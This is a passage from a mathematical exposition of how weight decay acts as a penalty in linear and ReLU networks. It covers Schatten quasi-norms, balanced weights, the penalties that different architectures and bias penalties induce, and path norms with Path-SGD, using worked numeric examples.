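$$\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\;\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F^2\;=\;L\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}.$$

At depth 2 the right-hand side is twice the nuclear norm. At any depth $L$ it is $L$ times the $p$-th power of the Schatten-$p$ quasi-norm, with $p=2/L$.

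The proof bounds the cost from below and then exhibits weights that meet the bound. The lower bound rests on a classical fact about matrix products: for every $k$, the product of the $k$ largest singular values of $W_L\cdots W_1$ is at most the product of the $k$ largest singular values of all the factors. This implies an inequality between sums, for every $p>0$:

$$\sum_i\sigma_i(W_L\cdots W_1)^p\;\le\;\sum_i\prod_{l=1}^L\sigma_i(W_l)^p .$$

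With $p=2/L$, the product on the right is, for each $i$, the geometric mean of $\sigma_i(W_1)^2,\dots,\sigma_i(W_L)^2$, so it is at most their average. Summing these averages over $i$ gives $\tfrac1L\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2$, because a squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. The balanced factorisation from the previous section attains the bound, because each of its $L$ layers has singular values $\sigma_i^{1/L}$ and therefore squared Frobenius norm $\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/L}$.

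*On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) proves the same bound in full using Hölder's inequality. Its definition of the ordering compares only the products of all the entries in two lists, which would not be enough. For example, (4, 0.25) and (1, 1) have the same product, but their sums are 4.25 and 2. The result still holds because the classical theorem the paper cites compares the products of the $k$ largest entries for every $k$.

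Xu, Lin and Zha (2017), in *A Unified Convex Surrogate for the Schatten-p Norm*, credit the depth-2 case to Srebro, Rennie and Jaakkola (2004) and Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), and extend it to many factors with a condition on width. A network with a hidden layer narrower than $r$ cannot compute $A$, while units beyond $r$ do not lower the penalty. In a training problem, the rank of the solution is not known in advance. The paper shows that the factorised problem has the same solutions as the penalised matrix problem if the width is at least the rank of a solution to the matrix problem. A narrower network limits the rank as well as applying the penalty.

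### Depth and rank

The matrices $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt2,0)$ have the same Frobenius norm, so a squared penalty on the matrix itself is equal for both. If each matrix is written as a product of factors, the smallest possible squared penalty on the factors differs between the two, and the difference grows with the number of factors.

| Depth $L$ | Cost of $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ | Cost of $\mathrm{diag}(\sqrt2,0)$ | Ratio |
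|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.78 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 8 | 4.76 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 20 | 10.72 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 200 | 100.70 | 1.99 |

The ratio approaches 2, which is the ratio of the ranks. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes weight decay on a deep linear network as a constraint on rank for this reason, since $2/L$ goes to zero as the depth grows. Expanding in $1/L$ shows what happens before the limit. For a matrix of rank $r$, the cost is approximately

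$$L\,r+2\sum_{i\le r}\ln\sigma_i ,$$

so a very deep network has a cost of about $L$ per unit of rank, plus a much milder charge for size.

At ordinary depths the penalty is still an imperfect proxy for rank. At depth 4, it is 12 for $\mathrm{diag}(9,0)$ and 8 for $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$, so the matrix of higher rank has the smaller penalty. Depth also makes the penalty non-convex. At depth 3, it is 3 for both $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. If it were convex, it would be at most 3 at their midpoint $\mathrm{diag}(0.5,0.5)$, but it is 3.78.

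### Smallest norm and balance are the same condition

The identity gives the smallest possible norm. It also lets us identify all the weights that achieve it: they are exactly the balanced ones.

All balanced weights achieve the minimum, because their layers always have the singular values $\sigma_i^{1/L}$. For the converse, take weights of smallest norm and apply the symmetry from the previous section, which replaces $W_l$ by $e^{tS}W_l$ and $W_{l+1}$ by $W_{l+1}e^{-tS}$, with any symmetric matrix $S$. At $t=0$ the total squared norm changes at the rate

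$$2\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left[S\,(W_lW_l^\top-W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1})\right]=-2\,\mathrm{tr}(S\,D_l).$$

At a minimum this rate must be zero for every $S$. Choosing $S=D_l$ gives $\|D_l\|_F^2=0$, so the weights are balanced.

Lindsey and Menon prove the equivalence for full-rank products more abstractly, using the Kempf–Ness theorem, which characterises the shortest vectors among those that a group of symmetries can turn into one another. They assume full rank because the theorem requires the symmetries to connect all the weights with a given product. This holds for full-rank products but can fail otherwise. For example, (0, 0) and (3, 0) both have product 0, but no rescaling turns one into the other. The direct argument above does not require the weights to be connected, so it covers products of every rank. However, their approach extends to other measures of size, showing that balanced weights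 also minimise the sum of the layers' Schatten-$p$ norms for $p>1$, though their proof leaves the case $p=1$ open.

They also describe a path from any full-rank starting point to balance. It is the gradient flow of $\tfrac12\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2$ when the weights may move only in directions that keep the product fixed. Along this path every imbalance matrix shrinks at the same rate:

$$D_l(t)=e^{-2t}D_l(0).$$

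For $x=uv$ we can check this directly. The only direction that keeps the product fixed is $(u,-v)$, and projecting the shrinking motion $(-u,-v)$ onto it gives

$$\dot u=-\frac{u^2-v^2}{u^2+v^2}\,u,\qquad \dot v=\frac{u^2-v^2}{u^2+v^2}\,v .$$

The imbalance $u^2-v^2$ therefore falls at the rate $2(u^2-v^2)$. Starting from (4, 1), it drops from 15 to 2.03 after one unit of time. The weights are then (2.27, 1.76), their product is still 4, and the sum of squares $u^2+v^2$ has fallen from 17 to 8.25.

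The rate is the same for every depth and every full-rank product because of the conservation law. Shrinking all the weights, $\dot W_l=-W_l$, multiplies every $D_l$ by $e^{-2t}$. This motion splits into a part that keeps the product fixed and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part leaves the imbalance unchanged, for the same reason that gradient flow on a loss does, so all of the decay comes from the part that keeps the product fixed. Gradient flow with weight decay includes the same shrinking motion, so it also drives the imbalance to zero.

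Running the norm-lowering flow on a computer takes some work, because each step requires solving a linear system that couples all the layers. Lindsey and Menon offer an alternative that descends on the squared imbalance instead. In the notation used here it is

$$\dot W_l=2\,(D_lW_l-W_lD_{l-1}),\qquad D_0=D_L=0,$$

which needs only matrix multiplications. It converges to balanced weights from any starting point, but the imbalance no longer follows a simple formula along the way.

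### Balance in control theory and tensor networks

The word "balanced" was used in control theory before it was used for neural networks. A linear system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$, $y=Cx$ turns an input signal $u$ into an output signal $y$ through an internal state $x$. Changing the coordinates of the state replaces $(A,B,C)$ by $(MAM^{-1},MB,CM^{-1})$ for an invertible $M$ and does not affect the relation between input and output. The system is norm-balanced if its coordinates minimise $\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2+\|C\|_F^2$. Differentiating as above gives $AA^\top+BB^\top=A^\top A+C^\top C$. If $A=0$, this becomes $BB^\top=C^\top C$, the balance condition for a two-layer network with weights $B$ and $C$. Helmke applied the Kempf–Ness theorem to norm-balanced systems in 1993, and Lindsey and Menon later adapted his approach to linear networks.

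Furman and colleagues extend the equivalence to tree tensor networks, the branching generalisation of linear networks from the previous section. At each connection between two nodes, they flatten both tensors into matrices and require the two matrices to have the same inner products between columns. They prove that weights have the smallest norm for the tensor they represent if and only if this condition holds at every internal connection. Any local minimiser of the norm for a given tensor is then also a global one, and all minimisers differ only by rotations of the connections.

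The equivalence fails once a network contains a loop. The simplest example is a network with a single square matrix that outputs the matrix's trace. Both $\mathrm{diag}(2,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ have trace 2. No change of basis lowers the norm of either matrix, so both satisfy the analogue of balance, but their squared norms are 4 and 2.

Furman and his co-authors prove that, for a tree network with a squared loss over all entries of a target it can represent, a local minimum is global if its weights have the smallest norm among all weights with the same output. Without the norm condition, a local minimum need not be global. They construct a small network that fails to fit one of its target's three entries, although no small change to its weights lowers the loss. Its weights have a squared norm of 14, while other weights with the same output have a squared norm of 8.

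### Solutions of the penalised problem

Kamber and Parhi study what the identity implies when the network must approximate a given matrix $M$. They minimise

$$\|M-W_L\cdots W_1\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda}{L}\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2 ,$$

with every hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller side of $M$, so that the network can compute any matrix of that shape. By the identity, this amounts to minimising $\|M-X\|_F^2+\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i(X)^{2/L}$ over matrices $X$. The product of any optimal weights solves the matrix problem, and every solution of the matrix problem is the product of some optimal weights. A 2025 paper by Chen, Jiang and Wang had already shown that optimal weights are always balanced.

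The matrix problem then splits into one-dimensional problems. An optimal $X$ has the same singular vectors as $M$, so each singular value $m$ of $M$ separately determines a singular value $\rho\ge0$ of $X$, by minimising $(m-\rho)^2+\lambda\rho^{q}$ with $q=2/L$. At depth 2 the answer is $\rho=\max(m-\lambda/2,\,0)$, which subtracts the same amount from every singular value. From depth 3 on, the answer jumps. It is zero for $m$ below the threshold

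$$m^*=\Bigl(1-\frac q2\Bigr)\,\lambda^{\frac1{2-q}}\,(1-q)^{\frac{q-1}{2-q}},$$

and above the threshold it exceeds $(\lambda(1-q))^{1/(2-q)}$.

With $\lambda=1$ and depth 4, the threshold is about 0.945, and no singular value of the solution lies strictly between 0 and 0.63. If $M$ has singular values 2 and 0.9, the depth-4 solution has singular values 1.81 and 0, while the depth-2 solution has 1.5 and 0.4. The deeper network removes the weak direction and shrinks the strong one less. Xu and colleagues mention the related criticism that the nuclear norm penalises large singular values too heavily.

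The optimal product is unique unless a singular value of $M$ lies exactly on the threshold, where zero and the smallest nonzero value allowed are equally good. Such matrices form a set of measure zero, so a matrix drawn from a continuous distribution almost surely has a unique optimal product. At depth 2 the matrix problem is strictly convex, so the optimal product is always unique. The weights are never unique when the product is nonzero, because we can rotate the hidden layers or flip signs. However, if the product is unique, every layer has the same Frobenius norm in every optimal solution.

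If $\lambda$ is so large that all the singular values of $M$ fall below the threshold, the optimal product is zero. When the largest singular value is 2, this happens at $\lambda=4$ for depth 2 and at about $\lambda=3.08$ for depth 4. Kamber and Parhi tested the prediction with 5,000 steps of gradient descent on a 25-by-30 Gaussian matrix at depth 3 and a 50-by-50 one at depth 4. The norm of the learned product fell to zero when $\lambda$ exceeded the predicted value.

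They chose the training settings for each $\lambda$ by exhaustive search, because from depth 3 on the problem has local minima that are not global. Setting all the weights to zero always gives a local minimum, since near zero the penalty grows with the square of the weights and the product only with a higher power. With $M=2$, $\lambda=1$ and depth 4, the objective at this local minimum is 4, while the best value is about 1.38. The one-dimensional problem in $\rho$ has the same local minimum at zero, so factorisation does not create it. Because training can end at such a minimum, results about optimal weights do not guarantee that training finds them.

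### How sharp the solutions are

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and measures how steeply the objective rises around the minimum. Without a penalty, solutions that compute the same function differ in sharpness. For the loss $(4-uv)^2$, the sharpness at a zero-loss solution is $2(u^2+v^2)$, which is 34 at (4, 1) and 16 at (2, 2). The balanced solution is therefore also the flattest, as Mulayoff and Michaeli proved in 2020 for products of any number of scalars.

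The penalty removes the variation, because it leaves only balanced solutions. For a product of $L$ scalars, Kamber and Parhi prove that all optimal weights have the same Hessian eigenvalues. If each factor has absolute value $w$, then $L-1$ of the eigenvalues are $4\lambda/L$, and the remaining one is

$$2Lw^{2L-2}+\frac{4\lambda}{L}-2\lambda .$$

The theorem is stated for every target not at the threshold, but its derivation divides by $w$, so the formula fails when the optimal product is zero. In that case it would give a negative eigenvalue at depth 3 or more, which is impossible at a minimum. Differentiating directly shows that all the eigenvalues are $2\lambda/L$ when the product is zero, so the solutions still have equal sharpness.

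For matrices, their result is weaker. They prove a lower bound on the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. This bound depends on $\lambda$, the number of weights, the norm of the optimal product and the common norm of the layers. Whether any minimum attains the bound is an open question.

### Different architectures, different penalties

A linear network with one output computes $\beta\cdot x$ for some vector $\beta$. Any architecture that connects every input to the output can represent every $\beta$, so changing the architecture changes only the induced penalty. Dai and colleagues computed the penalty for three basic designs of depth $d$. The table gives their formulas and the penalties for two vectors of equal length at depth 4.

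| Architecture | Induced penalty on $\beta$ | Cost of $(\sqrt2,0)$ | Cost of $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | $d\,\|\beta\|_2^{2/d}$ | 4.76 | 4.76 |
| Diagonal | $d\sum_i\lvert\beta_i\rvert^{2/d}$ | 4.76 | 8 |
| Convolutional, filters as long as the input | $d\sum_i\lvert\hat\beta_i\rvert^{2/d}$ | 8 | 4.76 |

In the fully connected network, depth produces no sparsity in $\beta$ because $\beta$ is a single row, whose only singular value is its L2 norm. The Schatten penalty therefore depends only on that norm. A diagonal network connects each input to the output through its own chain of weights, so the scalar result applies to each coefficient separately. In the convolutional network, $\hat\beta$ is the discrete Fourier transform of $\beta$, so the penalty favours vectors made up of few frequencies, such as the constant vector (1, 1), which has only one.

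With several outputs, the fully connected network has the Schatten penalty. The other two designs penalise the L2 norm of each column, raised to the power $2/d$, so they tend to remove an input or frequency from all the outputs at once.

At depth 2, a single formula covers every pattern of connections without shared weights. Each hidden unit $h$ contributes a vector $v_h$ that can be nonzero only at the inputs connected to that unit, and

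$$R(\beta)=2\min\Bigl\{\sum_h\|v_h\|_2 : \sum_h v_h=\beta\Bigr\}.$$

If one unit is connected to all the inputs (a fully connected network), the induced penalty on $\beta$ is twice its L2 norm. If each input has its own unit (a diagonal network), the penalty is twice the L1 norm. With one unit for every set of $k$ inputs, it is twice the $k$-support norm, which lies between the L2 and L1 norms. For $\beta=(1,1,1)$ and $k=2$, the smallest penalty is 4.24, reached by splitting $\beta$ equally among the three pairs of inputs, with contributions such as (0.5, 0.5, 0). The penalty would be 3.46 for the fully connected network and 6 for the diagonal one.

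Skip connections produce a penalty that changes with the size of the function. Consider $x=w+uv$, where one path has a single weight and the other has two. For a given $x$, the smallest squared norm of the weights is the minimum of $w^2+2|x-w|$ over $w$, which is $x^2$ for $|x|\le1$ and $2|x|-1$ beyond that. The penalty is therefore L2-type for small values, where only the short path is active, and close to an L1 penalty for large ones. Dai and colleagues prove a general version for residual linear networks, in which the penalty on $\beta$ approaches that of the shallowest path as $\beta$ shrinks and that of the deepest path as $\beta$ grows.

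Squared norm penalties on the weights of linear networks cannot induce every penalty. Dai and colleagues prove that such networks can induce an $\ell_p$ quasi-norm, the vector counterpart of Schatten-$p$, if and only if $2/p$ is a whole number. They also prove that these networks cannot induce the elastic net, which combines an L1 and an L2 penalty, or group penalties with overlapping groups, although other homogeneous models can induce both.

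Changing the penalty on the factors gives more freedom. Xu and colleagues prove that, if $1/p=1/p_1+\dots+1/p_L$ and the factors are wide enough,

$$\frac1p\|A\|_{S_p}^p=\min_{W_L\cdots W_1=A}\;\sum_{l=1}^L\frac1{p_l}\|W_l\|_{S_{p_l}}^{p_l},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_{S_p}$ is the Schatten-$p$ quasi-norm. Setting every $p_l=2$ recovers the squared-norm identity. The value $p=3/4$, which no depth can produce from squared norms, needs only two factors with Schatten-1.5 penalties, because $1/1.5+1/1.5=4/3$. For any $p$ below 1, enough factors make every factor penalty convex and differentiable, although the problem as a whole remains non-convex because the loss still depends on a product.

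## What the squared weight norm costs in a ReLU network

With a ReLU between the layers, the singular values of the product matrix no longer describe the function a network computes. The squared weight norm still corresponds to a penalty on that function, but the penalty is calculated one neuron at a time.

Take one neuron with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, which computes $v\max(0,w\cdot x)$. Rescaling the neuron by a factor $c>0$ turns half the squared norm into

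$$\tfrac12\bigl(c^2\|w\|^2+v^2/c^2\bigr).$$

Half the squared norm has a minimum of $\|w\||v|$, reached at $c^2=|v|/\|w\|$, where the incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm. For $w=(3,4)$ and $v=0.2$, half the squared norm is 12.52. Rescaling to $w=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v=1$ lowers it to 1.

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the smallest value over all rescalings is therefore $\sum_k\|w_k\||v_k|$. If we rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, its outgoing weight becomes $a_k=\|w_k\|v_k$ and the sum becomes $\sum_k|a_k|$. Weight decay on both layers thus amounts to an L1 penalty on the output layer, as Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. Parhi and Nowak (2023) report in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* that a version of the result appeared in 1998 but did not become well known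 until its rediscovery in 2015.

The L1 form explains why weight decay can switch neurons off. Suppose two neurons with unit incoming weights output 2 and 1 on the only training example, whose label is 2. The output weights must satisfy $2a_1+a_2=2$, the equation from the first section. If we freeze the incoming weights and apply a tiny weight decay to the output layer, the penalty is L2. The best solution is then close to (0.8, 0.4) and uses both neurons. If we keep the two directions but let the incoming weights change length, and decay both layers, the penalty is L1. The best solution is then close to (1, 0) and uses only the first neuron.

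Sparsity in this sense means few distinct neuron directions. Splitting a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, leaves $\sum_k|a_k|$ unchanged, so a minimiser can have many active neurons that compute the same function as a few. Training may also stop short of a minimiser. In *PathProx*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that gradient descent with weight decay seldom finds the sparse solutions, and propose a proximal algorithm that penalises the sum of norm products directly.

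### The neural balance theorem

The rescaling argument applies to any homogeneous unit, meaning one whose activation satisfies $\sigma(cz)=c\,\sigma(z)$ for $c>0$. In Yang and colleagues' version of the neural balance theorem, if some weights minimise a loss plus a positive multiple of their squared norm, then every homogeneous unit has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm. Otherwise, rescaling an unequal unit would lower the penalty without changing the loss.

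The theorem holds for any data, any loss and any strength of weight decay. It also holds for convolutional networks, where the unit is a whole channel. It requires only that the unit can be rescaled without changing the rest of the network. A bias counts as an incoming weight if the penalty includes it.

The argument extends to local minima, since rescaling by a factor close to 1 changes the weights only slightly. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) proves the corresponding result for whole layers, that any local minimum satisfies $\|W_l\|_F^2+\|b_l\|^2=\|W_{l+1}\|_F^2$, where $b_l$ is the bias vector of layer $l$.

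In linear networks, balanced weights always have the smallest norm for their product. In a ReLU network, balanced weights may not have the smallest norm for the function they compute, because balance only ensures that rescaling individual neurons cannot reduce the norm. For example, the network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x)$ has two balanced neurons and a squared norm of 4, yet it computes the zero function, which needs no neurons. To find the smallest squared norm for a function, we must also minimise over all the sets of neurons that compute it.

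The theorem applies to minimisers of a penalised loss, while the conservation law of Du and colleagues applies to the path gradient flow takes without a penalty. In the earlier example of $x=uv$ with target 2, gradient flow from (10, 0.1) stays unbalanced and ends with a half squared norm of about 50. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(u^2+v^2)$ to the squared loss makes every minimiser balanced for any $\lambda>0$. At $\lambda=0.001$ the minimisers have $|u|=|v|\approx1.414$ and a half squared norm of about 2. Without weight decay, then, the squared norm of a trained network can be much larger than the smallest squared norm that gives the same function.

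### Functions of one variable

In a network with a single input, the neuron $v\max(0,wx+b)$ is flat on one side of the point $x=-b/w$ and has slope $vw$ on the other. Its cost $|w||v|$ is the size of the change in slope at this kink. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the cost does not depend on where the kink is.

Adding up the neurons gives the total change of slope. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, proved that the smallest half squared norm for a function $f$, with unpenalised biases and as many neurons as needed, is

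$$R(f)=\max\Bigl(\int|f''(x)|\,dx,\;|f'(-\infty)+f'(\infty)|\Bigr).$$

For a piecewise linear function, the integral is the sum of the absolute changes in slope. The second term accounts for the linear part of the function. The line $f(x)=x$ has no kinks, but a ReLU network needs two neurons to compute it, as $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, with a total penalty of 2. Many papers avoid this term by adding an unpenalised linear function $ax+c$ to the network, which they call a free skip connection.

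Consider a tent that rises from 0 at $x=-1$ to 1 at $x=0$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$. Three neurons compute it:

$$\max(0,x+1)-2\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1).$$

The tent's slope is 0, then 1, then −1, then 0, so it changes by 1, 2 and 1 in absolute value, and the cost is 4. Balanced weights achieve this cost, with $w=v=1$ for the outer neurons and $w=\sqrt2$, $v=-\sqrt2$ for the middle one. Moving the tent sideways does not change the cost, but halving its width at the same height doubles the slopes and so doubles the cost.

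A smooth function needs infinitely many neurons but can still have a finite cost. The bump $(1+\cos\pi x)/2$ has the same height and base as the tent, and its cost is $2\pi\approx6.28$. This is higher than the tent's cost because the bump's steepest slope is $\pi/2$ rather than 1. The penalty depends on how much the slope changes, not on the number of neurons.

Savarese and colleagues show that, when the network has more neurons than training examples, minimising the loss with weight decay gives a function that minimises the loss plus $\lambda R(f)$ over all functions. The penalty $R$ is convex in $f$, although the training problem is not convex in the weights.

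### Why different interpolants tie

Minimising $R$ does not always determine a single function. Take the four points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). The slopes between neighbouring points are 0, 1 and 2, so any function through them must increase its slope by at least 2 in total. Many functions do so with no waste:

- the hinge $2\max(0,x-1.5)$, which has one kink;
- the straight-line interpolant $\max(0,x-1)+\max(0,x-2)$, which has two;
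- a curve that equals 0 up to $x=1$, follows $(x-1)^2$ up to $x=2$ and continues with slope 2, which has a continuum of tiny kinks.

All three have a cost of exactly 2, as does any weighted average of them. Savarese and colleagues prove that joining the data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, gives a minimiser, but there may be many others. They trained networks with 20 and 100 hidden units on the same ten points with a weight decay of $10^{-5}$. Both networks reached the optimal cost of 4.35 but computed different functions.

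Ties arise because the L1 penalty is the same for one large change of slope as for several small ones that add up to it. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, instead replace each $|w_kv_k|$ in the penalty with $|w_kv_k|^p$, where $0<p<1$. At $p=1/2$ the penalty is $\sqrt2$ for the hinge, 2 for the straight-line interpolant and infinite for the curve. For networks with one input and a free linear term, they prove that every minimiser of the new penalty also minimises the L1 version and needs at most $N-2$ neurons for $N$ data points. The minimiser is unique for almost every $p$, and it has the fewest possible neurons when $p$ is below a threshold that depends on the data.

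### What a penalty on the biases changes

Ordinary weight decay can also break ties if it includes the biases. The half squared norm of a neuron is then $\tfrac12(v^2+w^2+b^2)$, and its smallest value over rescalings is

$$|v|\sqrt{w^2+b^2}=|v||w|\sqrt{1+(b/w)^2}.$$

Since the kink lies at $x=-b/w$, a change of slope at position $x$ now costs its size times $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, prove that the cost of a function is the integral of $\sqrt{1+x^2}\,|f''(x)|$ when the network has a free linear term. For the interpolants above, this gives:

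| Interpolant | Kinks | Cost with free biases | Cost with penalised biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 2 | 3.606 |
| Curve with a quadratic piece | Infinitely many | 2 | 3.620 |
| Straight lines between points | 2 | 2 | 3.650 |

The hinge is now the unique minimiser. All three functions change slope by 2 in total and, to fit the data, must have the same average kink position, 1.5. Because $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ curves upwards, its average over spread-out kinks is larger than its value at their average position. The penalty is therefore smallest when all the kinks are at a single point.

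The preference is weak, though, and depends on where the data lie. Far from the origin $\sqrt{1+x^2}$ is almost a straight line, so shifting the four points by 10 reduces the difference in penalty between the hinge and the straight-line interpolant from about 0.045 to less than 0.0002. The penalty itself also depends on position, and for the tent it is 4.83 when centred at 0 and about 40.2 when centred at 10.

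Boursier and Flammarion prove that when the biases are penalised, the interpolant of smallest cost is unique. It also has the fewest possible kinks, provided the data contain no run of six or more points along which the straight-line interpolant keeps bending the same way. They give a counterexample with a longer run, so some such condition is necessary. For classification with one input, they need no condition on the data.

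Boursier and Flammarion trained networks with 200 hidden neurons and a weight decay of $10^{-3}$. With penalised biases, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that could fit the data. With free biases, the kinks were scattered and one part of the function was almost smooth. When training started from small weights, however, both versions gave sparse functions. They attribute this to the implicit regularisation of gradient-based training, which treats biases like any other weights.

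### Several inputs and several outputs

With several inputs, a neuron bends the function along a line or plane, and its cost with a free bias is still $\|w\||v|$. *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets* (2019) expresses the cost of a whole function through the Radon transform, which records the function's integral over every hyperplane. After the transform is suitably filtered and differentiated twice, each neuron appears as a single spike of size $\|w\||v|$, and the function's cost is the total size of the spikes. According to Parhi and Nowak, this means that the training problem with a free linear term always has some minimiser with fewer neurons than data points.

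Replacing $|f''|$ with the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the Hessian of $f$ and integrating over larger and larger balls, with a suitable normalisation, does not give the correct cost. Savarese and colleagues construct a radial bump for which this quantity is zero, although the network that computes the bump has a positive cost.

With several outputs, the outgoing weights of a neuron form a vector $v_k$, and the penalty becomes $\sum_k\|w_k\|\|v_k\|$. If we rescale each neuron so that its incoming weights have length 1, this is a group lasso, which tends to set whole vectors $v_k$ to zero. It also encourages outputs to share neurons. If two outputs each use the same neuron with outgoing weight 1, the penalty is $1+1=2$ for two separate copies and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ for one shared neuron with outgoing weights $(1, 1)$.

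*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) proves that replacing two neurons with one shared neuron lowers the penalised loss if the two feed separate sets of outputs and their incoming weights are close enough, even if not identical. It also proves that, for $N$ examples and $D$ outputs, the penalised loss has a minimiser with at most $\min(N^2, ND)$ neurons.

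### Deeper networks

The balance theorem holds at every unit of a deep network, so at a minimiser with $L$ weight matrices and free biases the total squared norm is

$$\tfrac12\|W_1\|_F^2+\tfrac12\|W_L\|_F^2+\sum_{\text{units}}\|w\|\|v\|.$$

In networks of depth 3 or more, the penalty no longer separates into independent terms for each neuron. A weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another, so it appears in the products for both neurons.

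The cost of $f+g$ is at most the sum of the costs of $f$ and $g$, because two networks of the same depth can run side by side with their outputs added. If the biases are not penalised, multiplying $f$ by $c>0$ multiplies its cost by $c^{2/L}$. At depth 4, halving a function therefore reduces its cost by only about 29 per cent, whereas a convex penalty that is zero at the zero function would fall by at least half. Ongie and Parhi develop the theory of the resulting function spaces, which are quasi-Banach spaces, where the triangle inequality holds only up to a constant factor.

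Savarese and colleagues left open how depth changes the cost in fully connected ReLU networks. For many deep networks running in parallel, they show that depth replaces the L1 penalty with an $\ell_{2/L}$ penalty, as in diagonal linear networks. They also trained fully connected networks with two, three and four hidden layers on their ten points, and found what they describe as anecdotal evidence that the learned functions still minimise the one-hidden-layer cost.

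Another approach is to choose a more tractable penalty. Shenouda and colleagues penalise each function in a chain of compositions by its one-hidden-layer cost, and prove that the resulting problem has a solution that is a deep network of finite width. Parhi and Nowak explain that the matching architecture has extra linear layers and skip connections, and that the penalty is a variant of weight decay. The result therefore does not describe a standard deep network with ordinary weight decay. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) defines another norm for deep ReLU networks and relates it to the cost in squared weights.

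### The path norm and rescaling

Yang and colleagues call $\|w\|\|v\|$ the path norm of a unit, but the term also has another meaning. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro introduced a path regulariser that applies at any depth. For each path from an input to an output, multiply the weights along it. The path norm $\phi_p$ is the $\ell_p$ norm of the list of products:

$$\phi_p=\Bigl(\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{e\in\text{path}}|w_e|^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

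With one input and one hidden layer, $\phi_1$ equals $\sum_k|w_k||v_k|$. With several inputs, the two can differ. For two neurons with incoming weights (3, 4) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights 1 and 2, the sum of norm products is 7, while $\phi_1=9$ and $\phi_2=\sqrt{29}\approx5.39$.

Rescaling a hidden unit does not change $\phi_p$, because every path through the unit uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factors $c$ and $1/c$ cancel. The 2017 survey by Neyshabur and colleagues relates the path norm to max-norm regularisation, which limits the norm of each unit's incoming weights. In a layered network of depth $d$, $\phi_p$ equals the largest of these norms raised to the power $d$, minimised over all rescalings. A single forward pass can compute $\phi_p$, even though a deep network has exponentially many paths, because the sum over paths factorises layer by layer.

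Unlike the weight decay penalty, the path norm is no lower when units share a neuron than when they use separate copies of it. In the example with two outputs and unit weights, $\phi_1$ is 2 either way. The 2015 paper proves that any function a layered network computes can be rewritten, without raising its path norm, so that every hidden unit feeds only one other unit.

The path norm also shows a problem with plain gradient descent. Suppose we rescale a hidden unit so that its incoming weights grow by a factor of $c$ and its outgoing weights shrink by the same factor. The derivative of the loss with respect to each incoming weight then shrinks by a factor of $c$, but for the two networks to remain equivalent after a step, the change to that weight would have to grow by a factor of $c$. The gradient step is therefore too small by a factor of $c^2$ for the incoming weights and too large by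 the same factor for the outgoing weights.

*Path-SGD* (2015) corrects this by measuring the size of a step by how much it changes the path products, rather than the weights. Solving for one weight at a time gives an update that divides each derivative by

$$\gamma_e=\sum_{\text{paths through }e}\;\prod_{e'\neq e}w_{e'}^2,$$

in the version with $p=2$. For an incoming weight, $\gamma_e$ falls by a factor of $c^2$ under the rescaling, which is the correction needed.

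For $x=uv$, the update divides the gradient for $u$ by $v^2$ and the gradient for $v$ by $u^2$. With target 2 and step size 0.01, one step takes $(u, v)$ from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01) and from (10, 0.1) to (10.1, 0.101). Both products are 1.0201. One step of plain gradient descent from the same two points gives products of about 1.02 and 2.0002.

The extra computation is about one forward and backward pass on a single example per batch. Neyshabur and colleagues checked the invariance on four image datasets by training from an ordinary initialisation and from a randomly rescaled copy of it, and the learning curves coincided. The invariance applies only to rescaling of hidden units, so two networks that compute the same function with different sets of neurons can still have different path norms and follow different training trajectories.

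## How training without a penalty favours sparse and low-rank solutions

If a coefficient is written as a product of two numbers and the loss has no penalty, the conservation law alone determines which solution gradient flow reaches.

### The speed of a product

Let $x=uv$, let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $x$, and let $d=u^2-v^2$, which gradient flow keeps constant. Since $\dot u=-gv$ and $\dot v=-gu$,

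$$\dot x=\dot u\,v+u\,\dot v=-g\,(u^2+v^2)=-g\sqrt{d^2+4x^2}.$$

Trained directly, $x$ moves at the rate $-g$. Training it as a product multiplies this rate by $\sqrt{d^2+4x^2}$, which is $|d|$ at $x=0$ and roughly $2|x|$ once $|x|$ is much larger than $|d|$. When $d$ is small, large coefficients therefore move much faster than those near zero, which barely move.

To find where this motion ends, divide both sides by the square root. Since $1/\sqrt{d^2+4x^2}$ is the derivative of $\tfrac12\operatorname{arcsinh}(2x/|d|)$, the equation becomes

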